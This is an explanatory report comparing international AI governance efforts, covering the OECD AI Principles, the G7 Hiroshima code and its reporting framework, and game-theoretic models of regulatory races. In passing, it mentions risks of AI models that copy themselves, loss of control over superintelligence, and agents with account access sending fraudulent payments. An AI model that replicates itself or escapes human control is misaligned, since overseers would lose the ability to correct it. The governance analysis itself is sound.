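# International approaches to AI governance compared: safety, inclusion and speed

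## Why governments try to coordinate on AI, and how to compare their attempts

International AI governance is the set of agreements, organisations and shared practices through which states try to manage AI together, without a world government to settle their disputes. *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) describes its aim as cooperation that increases the benefits of AI and reduces its risks. In practice, the term covers statements of principle, voluntary codes for companies, summits, expert panels, a treaty, and national or regional laws that apply to companies abroad.

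Nearly all of this has appeared since 2019, and most of it since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The main cases appeared in this order:

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopts its AI Principles |
| 2023 | The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, starts the Hiroshima AI Process; the United Kingdom hosts the first AI summit at Bletchley Park |
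| 2024 | The European Union adopts its AI Act; the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, opens its AI treaty for signature; Seoul hosts a summit |
| 2025 | Paris hosts a summit; the United States and China publish AI action plans three days apart; the United Nations creates a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue |
| 2026 | India hosts a summit; the UN panel publishes its preliminary report |

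### Why one country's rules may fall short

Someone in one country can use a model trained in another to break into a hospital's computers in a third. If the hospital's government banned the model at home, that would not stop the break-in. The governments that met at Bletchley Park called many AI risks "inherently international in nature". *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal article on states' duty to regulate AI, quotes that line and adds that the forces driving AI development make the necessary cooperation extremely hard.

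Companies facing strict rules can also look for a more permissive jurisdiction. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, warns of this regulatory arbitrage. The opposite problem is fragmentation, where a firm that sells worldwide has to satisfy dozens of rulebooks. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, argues that governments and companies will have to accept more of one problem to reduce the other. That may push countries with similar interests to form clubs with common rules, though competition between them will make this harder.

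Most governments also have little direct control over the leading AI companies. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. Five American companies held an estimated 71% of the world total at the end of 2025. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) counts 59 notable models from the United States in 2025 and 35 from China, and a single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. A government elsewhere can restrict what companies sell on its territory, but it can't inspect the laboratories where they develop their models.

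Concentration might make agreement easier, since few parties need to agree. Roberts and colleagues think a deal between China, the EU and the United States could be enough to reduce the key risks, legitimacy aside. But they found little consensus among the three on what to do.

Governments also fear falling behind. *Artificial Promises or Real Regulation?* (de Roucy-Rochegonde, 2025), a study for the French institute Ifri, describes strong opposition to "tying our hands" while other powers could use AI without restriction. When tighter regulation came up in September 2026, President Donald Trump said that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, according to a Reuters report cited in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*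 (2025) calls the resulting pattern the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which governments profess support for responsible AI, then defer or dilute the constraints that would slow them down.

### A payoff table for two countries

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes this fear precise. Suppose countries A and B each choose strict or lax rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. A country that chooses lax rules gains 1, in growth or military advantage, but causes harm of size *r* to both countries, because the harm crosses the border. If both choose lax rules, each gains 1 and suffers harm of 2*r*. If both choose strict rules, each gets 0.

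Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, built this game for a different choice, whether to let AI systems design their own successors, but the arithmetic works for regulation once the labels change. With *r* = 3/4 the payoffs are as follows, A's first:

| | B strict | B lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A strict** | 0, 0 | −3/4, 1/4 |
| **A lax** | 1/4, −3/4 | −1/2, −1/2 |

If B is strict, A gets 1/4 from lax rules and 0 from strict ones. If B is lax, A gets −1/2 from lax rules and −3/4 from strict ones. So A does better with lax rules whatever B does, and the same goes for B. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both end up at −1/2 when they could have had 0 by both being strict. A promise alone doesn't solve it, because each side gains 1/4 by breaking the promise. A penalty larger than 1/4 would, but states have no common authority to detect a breach and impose the penalty.

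How often does the real world look like this table? Going lax always changes a country's own payoff by 1 − *r*, so the temptation exists only when *r* is below 1. Mutual laxity is worse than mutual strictness only when *r* is above 1/2. The dilemma therefore needs a harm between those two values. (With more countries the range widens. If twenty countries each harm all the others in this way, the lower limit drops from 1/2 to 1/20, since each one ignores the damage it does to the other nineteen.)

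Below the lower limit, both countries are better off with lax rules, and an agreement has nothing to fix. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) contains a borderline case. In each round of its game, two unsafe players get 2 points each and two safe players get 1 each, which game theorists call Deadlock. But unsafe play also builds up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, two safe players can each expect 59 points, while two unsafe players can each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. On those figures, two safe players do better than two unsafe ones once the risk of disaster passes about 13%, even though playing unsafe is still tempting in every round.

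Above the upper limit, it is in a country's own interest to be strict, even without a treaty. With *r* = 3/2, a country that goes lax alone ends up at −1/2, which is worse than if it had stayed strict. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all economically relevant work, could fall in this range. In their model, two states each choose to pause or race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Pausing is the best choice for both if losing control would be bad enough relative to the benefit of winning. The result therefore depends on how bad leaders believe losing control would be. Rivals that are nearly level are also the most tempted to race, and Roussel and colleagues concede that there currently seems to be limited room for a moratorium.

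The game changes again if the harms don't add up, so that one careless country is enough to cause the whole disaster and a second makes it no worse. With *r* = 3/2, Conitzer shows that the game then has two stable outcomes. If the other country is strict, it is best to be strict too (0 against −1/2). If the other is lax, the damage will happen anyway, so it is better to be lax and get the gain (−1/2 against −3/2). Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, while *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which applies the idea to a race for superintelligence, calls it a "trust dilemma". Governments in this situation mostly need assurance that the others will be strict, which inspections and shared test results could provide without any penalty.

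Technical standards pose a milder problem. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests AI systems on game-theoretic scenarios, classes standard-setting as a coordination game, in which everyone gains from using the same standard, though each may prefer its own. Once the parties have settled on a standard, they have little reason to abandon it, so a voluntary agreement may be enough.

All these games treat a country as a single player, whereas Chesterman stresses that private firms decide what to build, how quickly, with which safeguards and when to release it. The games also leave out domestic reasons for having rules. Eco-Business' *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* points out that China has built an extensive framework for AI risks at home while competing hard with the United States. Finally, the games treat AI regulation as a single choice, though it covers many different rules.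 A country gives up little by requiring labels on synthetic video but could give up a lot by limiting the training of frontier models, so the same two governments will probably agree easily on some rules and hardly at all on others.

### Kinds of group and kinds of text

A multilateral approach is open to all or nearly all states, as at the United Nations. A plurilateral approach starts with a limited group, such as the G7 or the OECD, and may let others join. A national approach is one state's own law or policy. The EU falls between the plurilateral and the national because its 27 member states make law together, and that law applies inside all of them. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) expect the deepest cooperation among like-minded allies and only limited agreement in wider groups. The cases can help test that expectation.

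The texts differ in legal force. Some are soft law, which means written commitments that no court or regulator can enforce. In 2021, all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics. Roberts and colleagues report that by early 2023 fewer than a quarter of them had worked with UNESCO to put its policy tools into effect, and the rest faced no consequences.

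A treaty binds the states that ratify it, meaning those that formally accept its obligations after signing. It usually binds companies only through the laws that each state then passes. An EU regulation binds companies and people in every member state without a separate national law, and regulators can fine those who break it.

In practice the categories overlap. Technical standards are voluntary until a law requires companies to follow them. An agreement can also set firmer terms for one party than for another. In the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement, states committed to keeping their technology laws in line with human rights but, as Chesterman notes, only "called on" companies to respect those rights.

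The wording of an agreement matters as much as its legal form. Every member of the G20, a group of major economies, supports fairness in AI. According to Roberts and colleagues, the EU took fairness to require bans on facial recognition, while China permitted technology that recognises ethnicity, in the name of social stability. Both could sign the same statement because it left this disagreement unresolved.

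### Many bodies and none in charge

Political scientists use the term "regime complex" for a group of overlapping bodies with none in charge of the others. Roberts and colleagues describe the one for AI as weak. It has some links, such as the G7's use of OECD work in the Hiroshima Process, but most bodies work separately. This does little harm when their subjects barely overlap, as with UN talks on autonomous weapons and standards for risk management in business, but more when several bodies do the same job. At least four international organisations write technical standards for AI, so a company can choose the forum that suits it.

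UN Secretary-General António Guterres and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman have both called for a central AI body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Roberts and colleagues think this is unworkable because AI spreads across every sector, people disagree about what counts as harm, and the technology lacks the physical bottlenecks of nuclear material. The bottleneck argument is much weaker for frontier models, since few companies own the computing power and few factories make the chips. Disagreement about harm remains a serious obstacle either way.

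They propose improving coordination among the existing bodies instead. They point to climate policy, which became more decentralised after the Copenhagen conference failed in 2009. They acknowledge the drawbacks: states can shirk, and civil-society groups with little money can't attend every forum. Kerry and colleagues see the overlap more favourably, because one forum can carry on when another stalls. Chesterman doubts that institutional design is the main difficulty, because those with the power to build something better may have little incentive to do it.

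In 2024, Roberts and colleagues saw only a slim chance of creating several new institutions by a strong democratic procedure, but in August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies at once. Neither makes rules, which may be why so many states could accept them.

### Five questions for every case

The cases differ too much for a single score, but the same questions apply to each:

- Who is in, and who had a part in writing the text?
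- What do the participants promise to do that they weren't doing already?
- How binding is the promise, and on whom?
- How fast did it move?
- Who checks whether anyone keeps the promise, and what happens if they don't?

Countries can be included in decisions about AI, in its benefits, or in both. Inclusion in decisions means having a real part in setting the agenda and the rules. According to Chesterman, the UN estimated in 2024 that only the G7 members were party to all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while a hundred other states were party to none. Inclusion in benefits means having access to AI, computing power, skills and the gains from them. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) counts 44 state-backed AI supercomputers in Europe and Central Asia by 2025, compared with 3 in the Middle East and North Africa and 2 in South Asia.

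A government can vote on every UN resolution about AI, or even chair a summit, and still lack the computing power to train a model. It can also buy chips and cloud services without being consulted on the rules. Many poorer countries care first about access, and Kerry and colleagues observe that people there often treat AI governance as one part of a wider programme for development.

Comparisons of speed should also separate the time it takes to adopt a text, the time until its obligations apply, and the time it takes to revise it. The EU's AI Act took about three years from proposal to adoption, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply more than a year later, in August 2025. Soft law can be quick to adopt, but the second measure means little when nobody has to comply. A treaty can take years to be ratified after it is signed.

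Ease of revision gets the least attention but may matter most for a technology that changes every few months. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers had to add generative AI in a hurry during negotiations. Chesterman connects this to an old dilemma in technology policy. Acting early is easy, but regulators don't yet know what the risks are, and by the time they do, acting is much harder. A text that is easy to amend eases this dilemma because regulators can act early and correct their mistakes later.

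## The OECD AI Principles

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted its Recommendation on AI in May 2019, earlier than any other text compared here, and has amended it twice. The Recommendation is soft law. It contains five principles for everyone who builds or uses AI and five recommendations to governments, and people usually call all ten the OECD AI Principles.

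### From expert group to G20

The OECD held a forum on AI in 2016 and a conference in 2017. In May 2018 its digital policy committee decided to form an expert group to work out what principles might be needed. According to the background notes to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the group had more than 50 members, from governments, companies, trade unions, civil society, universities and the technical community. It met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee drafted the Recommendation from the group's final paper and approved the draft in mid-March. Ministers adopted it on 22 May, about a year after the committee decided to form the group.

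Forty-two countries accepted the text at the start, including all 36 OECD members at the time. AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence* (2019) lists the other six as Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. Agence Europe noted that the United States had accepted the text but that China and some EU states, including Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus, had not.

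At their Osaka summit in June 2019, the leaders of China and the other G20 members welcomed a set of "G20 AI Principles" drawn from the OECD text. China, India, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa belong to the G20 but not to the OECD. Supporting the G20 version does not make a government an adherent to the Recommendation itself, which requires formal acceptance. At the end of 2023, neither China nor India was an adherent.

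An OECD Recommendation is only a political commitment, though the OECD expects adherents to do their best to carry it out. The OECD can also issue Decisions, which bind every member that doesn't abstain.

### What governments agreed to do

The five principles apply mainly to "AI actors", meaning the organisations and people that develop, deploy or operate AI. Adherents agree to promote the principles and put them into practice, but each state chooses whether to do this by law, by guidance or in some other way. A ministry that uses AI to assess benefit claims is an AI actor too, so the state should also follow the principles itself. In plain words, they are:

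- **Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.** AI should benefit people and the planet, for instance by reducing inequality and protecting the environment. A state should steer its use towards those ends.
- **Human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy.** AI actors should respect the law and people's rights, including labour rights, and keep humans able to oversee the system. A state should see that these protections hold throughout a system's life.
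- **Transparency and explainability.** People should know when they are dealing with AI, and anyone harmed by its output should get enough information to challenge it. A state should promote that disclosure and provide it for its own systems.
- **Robustness, security and safety.** Systems should work safely in normal use and under foreseeable misuse. A state should promote ways for people to override, repair or shut down a system that could cause undue harm.
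- **Accountability.** AI actors should keep records that let others trace how a system reached its output, and they should manage risks at every stage. A state should make clear that someone answers for the results.

The OECD recommends that governments invest in AI research and open data, and widen access to data, computing power and networks. They should review their regulations, let companies test new systems in controlled settings, and work towards interoperability, so that work done to satisfy one country's rules counts towards another's. They should also train people to use AI, support workers who lose their jobs to it, and cooperate on technical standards and comparable statistics.

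Most of the five recommendations to governments are about building an AI industry and a workforce that can use AI. Only the third deals with regulation, and one of its aims is "to encourage innovation and competition". It also contains the phrase "as appropriate" three times. A government that wanted to do very little could probably defend its record under any of the five.

### The shared definition

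The most widely copied part of the Recommendation is its definition of an AI system. The key requirement is that the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". A spam filter can do this by learning from examples which messages to block, whereas a spreadsheet formula only performs the calculation its author specified. The outputs must also be able to influence a physical or virtual environment, but this requirement is easy to meet. The definition covers both spam filters and frontier models.

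The current wording dates from November 2023. The OECD added "content" to the list of possible outputs to make clear that the text covers generative AI. It also recognised that some systems keep changing after deployment, and that a system's objectives may be implicit, so a system can qualify even if nobody wrote its goal down. The other edits were smaller. Input can come from people or machines, and "real" environments became "physical" ones, partly to match the wording used elsewhere.

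This revision came while the EU was in the last stages of negotiating its AI Act and the Council of Europe was drafting its treaty. The OECD (2024) reported in its review of the Recommendation that both had adopted the updated definition. The treaty's drafters, who finished in March 2024, also used a simplified account of the AI life cycle that the OECD didn't formally adopt until May. The OECD now lists the United States and the United Nations among those that use its definition and life cycle in legislation, regulation or guidance.

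A shared definition matters because a law on AI applies only to what it defines as AI. If two jurisdictions define it differently, the same credit-scoring program could be regulated in one and not in the other, and its maker would need two legal opinions before working out what to do. A common definition removes that first step. The duties can still differ, because a legislature can attach strict duties, weak ones or none to the same definition.

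### Why the text was quick to revise

The digital policy committee approved the new definition on 16 October 2023, and the OECD's Council, where member states take decisions, adopted it on 8 November. The wider revision took about five months. The committee's staff sent adherents a questionnaire in December 2023, the review was ready in late April, and ministers adopted the new text on 3 May 2024.

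The 2024 revision added passages on disinformation, deliberate and accidental misuse, environmental sustainability, and overriding or shutting down harmful systems. It also expanded the information that AI actors should disclose and called for companies to work with their suppliers and users on managing risk.

The revisions were quick partly because no parliament has to ratify a Recommendation and the committee that reviews the text also drafts the changes. But the OECD adopts its standards by consensus, so a member with a serious objection could have held up either revision. It probably helped that the changes created no enforceable duties, so governments and companies had little reason to fight over the wording. A revision of the AI Act is bound to attract more resistance because it affects what companies must do and what fines they risk.

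The OECD may not use this flexibility much. The next review is due within five years of the 2024 revision, and after that the committee only has to report once every ten years, though it can act sooner, as it did in 2023. Some adherents had already suggested checking whether the principles work for frontier models, but the revised text has no separate provisions for these models.

### Adherents and the Global Partnership on AI

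The OECD's overview page gives the number of adherents as 47, but it may be 48, because Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025) describes Saudi Arabia as one of ten adherents from outside the OECD, which has 38 members.

Canada and France founded the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) to carry out research and pilot projects on responsible AI. It launched in June 2020 with 15 members. In July 2024, at a meeting in New Delhi chaired by India, it merged with the OECD's own AI programme and kept the GPAI name. According to the OECD, the merged body began with 44 countries and has had 46 since Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026. The EU also takes part.

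GPAI gives countries outside the OECD more say in decisions than the OECD does. All its members take part as equals, so India and Senegal have the same standing as the United States when the group sets its work programme. But the OECD's Council still controls the Recommendation, and only OECD members can vote there.

According to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*, an applicant must adhere to the Recommendation, show that it is active in promoting responsible AI, be able to nominate qualified experts and pay €20,000 a year. All existing members must then agree. The fee is small for a government, but a country with few AI specialists may struggle to supply the experts.

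India, Senegal and Serbia belong to GPAI but weren't on the list of adherents to the Principles at the end of 2023. Egypt, Peru, Romania and Ukraine were on the list but don't belong to GPAI. Egypt and Senegal were the only African countries in either group.

### How much have adherents done?

To track implementation, the OECD asks officials in about 70 jurisdictions to report their AI policies twice a year. By January 2024 they had reported 1,020 initiatives, including 850 from the EU and the 46 countries that had adhered to the Principles by then. Forty-one of those 46 countries had a national AI strategy, whereas only a few countries worldwide had one in 2017.

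These figures show a lot of activity but can't show that the Recommendation caused it. ChatGPT alone would have led many governments to write a strategy. Adherents and the EU reported about 18 initiatives each, compared with about 7 each for the other jurisdictions, but adherents are mostly richer and have more officials to write policies and fill in surveys. Particular documents provide better evidence of influence. Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye told the OECD that they had drawn on the principles in their strategies, and the United Kingdom and Israel based their own non-binding principles on them.

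In February 2026 the OECD (2026) published a more systematic measure, the OECD.AI Index. According to its technical paper, the index combines 28 indicators to compare OECD member countries. The OECD first makes the data from different sources consistent and estimates missing values, then converts the figures to a common scale, weights them and adds them up. The weights are a matter of judgement, and different weights could change a country's position.

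The OECD's *AI Index* page describes the original plan for a measure that would draw on all ten principles, cover as many countries as possible and inform the 2024 review. The published version came out almost two years after that review and, as the OECD explains, focuses on the five recommendations to governments. It therefore measures things like investment and skills, and a high score is little evidence that a country's AI systems are fair, safe or open to challenge. The index is also meant to measure national AI capabilities, so a rich country with a large AI industry could score well for reasons that have little to do with the Recommendation.

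Governments' own use of AI is a more direct test, because they don't need to persuade or regulate anyone else. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* found that all OECD countries have at least one kind of safeguard for government use of AI. But only 14 of 36 require a risk assessment before a public body deploys an AI system, 11 carry out audits afterwards, and six have a public register of the algorithms they use. The accountability principle calls for risk management at every stage of a system's life, so most of these governments don't yet require their own public bodies to do what they recommended for everyone.

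### Vague, unenforced and written by rich countries?

In the 2024 review, adherents that reported difficulties said the main one was turning the principles' broad values into practical measures. Several wanted technical standards and certification, and some wanted the OECD to monitor and report on progress. Others thought the principles would not be enough without regulation. It is hard to know how widely adherents share these views, because only seventeen answered one of the review's questions about generative AI and seven answered another.

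White & Case's *AI Watch*, a law firm's guide to AI regulation, notes that the Recommendation creates no body to oversee compliance and that a company's obligations depend on the law of each adherent state. The OECD (2025) argues that its standards are widely implemented even though most are not binding, because they rest on evidence and consensus and come with toolkits and periodic reviews. That may be true of OECD standards in general, but the organisation is assessing its own work, and the figures on AI in government suggest that the Recommendation has a weaker record.

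Okolo and Raji (2026) argue in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that the OECD principles and similar frameworks are gaining momentum without most countries of the Global Majority, their term for a group that largely overlaps with the Global South. They contrast the OECD's ethical guidelines with the African Union's 2024 AI strategy, which covers electronic waste, data centres' water use and the loss of African knowledge and cultural identity. The OECD text mentions the environment only in general terms and contains nothing as specific about any region.

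Okolo and Raji also examine a Nigerian bill with its own list of AI principles, including fairness, transparency and accountability. Unlike the OECD text, the bill has no provisions on sustainability or inclusive growth, which they count as a gap. Their complaint about the OECD principles is therefore stronger on who took part than on content. Most African governments had no say in the Recommendation, and a country that joins today can accept or decline it but can't reopen the text.

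Defenders of the Recommendation can answer that it spread because it is vague. That is plausible for the G20, given that China and the EU disagree so much about what fairness requires. Governments also risk little by accepting principles they can interpret for themselves.

The definition is the most precise part of the Recommendation and the part that lawmakers have copied most closely, so vagueness doesn't explain its success. Like the principles, though, it is easy to accept. Using the same definition as everyone else saves work and requires almost nothing of a government, much as with the technical standards in the coordination game described earlier. The Recommendation has never included detailed duties that would burden governments or their companies, so its success doesn't show whether governments would accept them.

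The OECD is now trying to supply the missing detail in separate documents. The OECD (2026) lists two of them among the outcomes of its June ministerial meeting: guidance on how companies should check for and deal with harms from AI, and a pilot version of an AI Policy Toolkit for governments. The OECD also runs a reporting framework for AI developers, which grew out of the G7's Hiroshima Process. *From dialogue to delivery*, a November 2026 OECD article about workshops with Southeast Asian governments, concludes that the difficulty is no longer defining principles but making them work. The toolkit helps a government find gaps in its policies and see how other countries have filled them, and it deliberately doesn't rank anyone. That should make it easier for governments to use, but a government that ignores the gaps won't look worse than its neighbours.

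## The G7 Hiroshima AI Process

The OECD Principles apply to all AI and leave the details to each government. In 2023 the G7 built on them to write a more specific text for the companies that develop the most advanced systems. The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU takes part in its work. Nearly all frontier developers outside China are headquartered in a G7 country.

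### Five months from summit to code

G7 leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) at their summit in the city in May 2023, half a year after the release of ChatGPT. Over the summer the OECD surveyed the seven governments about generative AI, and on 30 October the leaders published a set of guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct. Both had the same 11 points, with more detail in the code. That December, ministers combined the two texts into a single policy framework (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*). The principles now cover everyone who builds or uses advanced AI, while the code is still only for developers.

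The speed is less surprising given how little the governments had to give up. No G7 government promised to pass a law or fine anyone, so none could put itself at a disadvantage by keeping its word, and the dilemma in the payoff table never arose. The code also lets each jurisdiction carry out the actions in its own way, so the EU, which was finishing a binding law, and the United States, which was relying on voluntary commitments, could both accept it without changing their approaches.

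The drafters also had earlier texts to work from, including the OECD Principles, which supplied the general aims. In July 2023, seven American companies had made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and watermarks. All eight have a close counterpart in the code, so those companies could hardly object to it.

Having so few governments negotiate probably also sped up the process, but the process was less inclusive as a result. The European Commission gave the public about a week in October to comment on the draft principles, and governments outside the G7 and the EU had no vote on the text.

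It took much longer to set up a way to find out what companies did about the code. According to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), a British government page, the G7 asked the OECD to do this after ministers issued their Trento Declaration in March 2024. The OECD ran a pilot that summer and opened its reporting framework on 7 February 2025, 15 months after the leaders published the code.

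### The 11 actions

Two of the actions are about finding and reducing risks. Before releasing a system, a developer should have it tested by both its own staff and independent outsiders. The code lists dangers to look for, including help with biological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, threats to critical infrastructure and models that copy themselves. After release, the developer should keep looking for vulnerabilities and misuse, for instance by rewarding people who report flaws. The code doesn't specify how much testing is enough or which results should stop a release.

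Three more of the code's provisions concern disclosure. Developers should publish the capabilities, limits and suitable uses of every significant new release, share information about incidents with other developers, governments and researchers, and publish their policies on risk and privacy. The code sets no deadline for reporting an incident and names no authority to receive the report.

Three more actions cover model security, AI-generated content and data. Developers should secure their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run a copy of the model. They should use watermarks or similar methods to identify AI-generated content "where technically feasible". They should also take appropriate care with training data, personal data and intellectual property. This last action does not specify whether a company needs permission to train on copyrighted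 work, and the G7 countries' laws differ on this.

The remaining three are to prioritise safety research, build AI for areas such as climate change, health and education, and help develop technical standards. It would probably be hard to show that a company had broken any of these, since almost every large developer does some of each.

The code doesn't set a threshold for an "advanced AI system". Bogen and colleagues explain that, for reporting, the OECD uses roughly its own broad definition of AI. A school or a bus operator can therefore report under a code that the G7 wrote for companies such as OpenAI.

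### How an organisation reports

Under the rules that Bogen and colleagues describe, an organisation can report only if it is based in an OECD country, a GPAI member or another country that adheres to the OECD Recommendation. China belongs to none of these groups, so Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba can't take part.

The organisation fills in a questionnaire with seven themes, which together cover the 11 actions:

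1. identifying and evaluating risks;
2. managing risks and securing information;
3. publishing information about AI systems;
4. internal governance and handling of incidents;
5. labelling and tracing AI-generated content;
6. research and investment in safety;
7. wider benefits, such as teaching people about AI.

The organisation then attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and the OECD publishes them in full. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They don't check whether the answers are true.

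Organisations should report again every year. The OECD can remove an organisation from its list of participants for failing to do so, giving inaccurate information or acting out of line with its own report. The last ground could in principle give the code some force, but the OECD doesn't investigate what companies do, so a journalist, a rival or a former employee would probably have to find the breach first. The OECD also warns readers that a listing doesn't certify compliance.

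The first version of the questionnaire had 39 questions, most of them open, and the answers were hard to compare. The 24 reports from 2025 that Bogen and colleagues studied ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about its models. Readers would have struggled to tell which company tested its models most thoroughly.

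The OECD launched the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* on 28 May 2026, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers in Paris. It has 31 numbered questions, many with tick boxes. An organisation now states whether it develops models, builds applications or deploys them, and can concentrate on the questions that fit its role. New questions cover AI agents, which are systems that can carry out tasks such as sending emails or running code with little supervision. The G7 didn't have to renegotiate the code of conduct to add these questions.

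Tick boxes make it easy to count how many organisations report a practice, but some of the options are odd. One listed copyright "safeguard" is to carry out AI training that makes "a non-consumptive use of any underlying data". A company could tick this box without changing how it trains, and the wording is closer to an argument the company might make if authors sued it than to a protection for authors.

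### Who reported and who didn't

Twenty-five organisations reported in 2025. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* (2026) counts another 31 reports between June and September 2026, all under version 2.0. Four more followed in November. The OECD list gives these home countries:

| Based in | 2025 | June–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 7 |
| United States | 7 | 6 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
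| France | 0 | 9 |
| Italy and the United Kingdom | 0 | 0 |
| Other countries | 5 | 4 |

Sixteen of the 31 organisations had also reported in 2025. Nine of the 15 newcomers were French, in the year France chaired the G7. Japan, which started the process, had the most reports in 2025. Organisations seem to report when their own government promotes the scheme, but no Italian organisation has reported, even though Italy chaired the G7 while the OECD was designing the framework.

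Among frontier developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both 2025 and 2026. Google reported in 2025, and the 2026 list includes an unnamed American report that is probably Google's. Amazon reported in 2025 but had not renewed its report by the end of November 2026. Meta and xAI, the developer of Grok, have never reported.

When version 2.0 came out, the OECD (2026) named 55 organisations that had promised to use it, including Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. Only 20 had reported by the end of November, and Mistral was not one of them. Nine of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 had not submitted a new report for more than a year. The OECD initially encouraged organisations to report by 1 September for inclusion in its next analysis, but it will now accept reports until 15 January 2027.

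The OECD designed version 2.0 to attract smaller organisations, with some success. The newcomers include the Paris public transport operator RATP, the freelancing marketplace Malt and the legal-research firm Jus Mundi. The Canadian company Cohere seems to be the only newcomer that trains large general-purpose models. The rise from 25 to 31 reports therefore adds little information about frontier AI, where a few missing companies matter more than dozens of extra participants.

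### OpenAI's report, and Anthropic's

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is long and fairly detailed. Asked first how it classifies risks, OpenAI says it rates models for dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework. A model rated "High" must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI deploys it, and one rated "Critical" must have them before OpenAI develops it further. This answer is meaningful because it ties a rating to a decision. However, OpenAI decides for itself when the safeguards are sufficient, and it doesn't explain how in its answer.

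OpenAI's answer on testing includes some facts that a reader can check. Before launching GPT-4o, the company worked with more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries, who together spoke 45 languages. It also worked with the American and British AI safety institutes and two independent testing groups, METR and Apollo. For details, OpenAI links to its system cards, which describe a model's risks and tests. It had already published these cards, so the report mostly gathers existing information in one place.

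Other answers are much vaguer. OpenAI writes that important findings from monitoring "can be fed back" into later versions of a model, but doesn't say whether they usually are. It says it uses secure environments for "certain types of testing", to its own internal standards, but doesn't say which tests take place elsewhere. The answers on testing also give no example of a result that delayed or stopped a release, which would have been the best evidence that the tests affect decisions.

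Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), published on the same day, is much shorter. Anthropic answers a few questions directly, such as how it trains staff on its safety policy, but mostly refers readers to its online Transparency Hub. This saves work, and the hub may well be more useful than a long form. However, Anthropic can change the hub at any time, and it last updated *Voluntary Commitments*, the part that the report cites most, in July 2026. Readers who follow the report's links will therefore find a later text, and can't easily compare what Anthropic was doing in 2025 and 2026.

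The hub also lists the G7 code alongside commitments that Anthropic made elsewhere, including at the Seoul summit, and gives the same practices as evidence for all of them. This is sensible for a company, but it suggests that the code requires little beyond what a developer with several such commitments already does.

### Findings on risk management and agents

The OECD's first analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025), covers 20 of the reports from 2025. Its summary describes increasingly sophisticated ways of evaluating risk, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail, and the use of AI tools to study how models behave. Larger technology firms tended to have more advanced practices, especially for risks to society as a whole. This is plausible because they have more money and safety staff, but they also have more people to write reports, and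 the OECD had no way to tell whether a firm had better practices or had only described them better.

The 2026 reports give the first comparable figures on agents. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) finds that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents. Twenty of those 26 report specific practices for identifying the risks agents pose, and 16 describe how they manage agents over a system's life.

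Only eight of the 26 describe assessing the whole system, which includes the model, the tools it can use, the data it can reach and the other systems it connects to. This matters a great deal for agents, because a model that can only write text might produce a bad email, but with access to a company's accounts it could also send the email and pay a fraudulent invoice. One of the eight is a firm with fewer than ten employees that checks what each AI tool could do without human action, so the approach doesn't need a large safety team.

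The result on agents is more reliable than the one on whole-system assessment. The questionnaire has a box for practices aimed at agents, so the six organisations that reported none probably had none. It has no box for whole-system assessment, so some organisations may do it without having thought to mention it. But all 31 organisations chose to take part, so the average company that uses agents probably does less than these figures suggest.

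Bogen and colleagues, drawing on interviews and 110 survey responses, conclude that writing a report has some internal value for a company. It can push a firm with immature processes to improve them, and it gives a larger firm a reason to coordinate teams that rarely talk to each other. However, the evidence for these benefits comes largely from people involved in the process.

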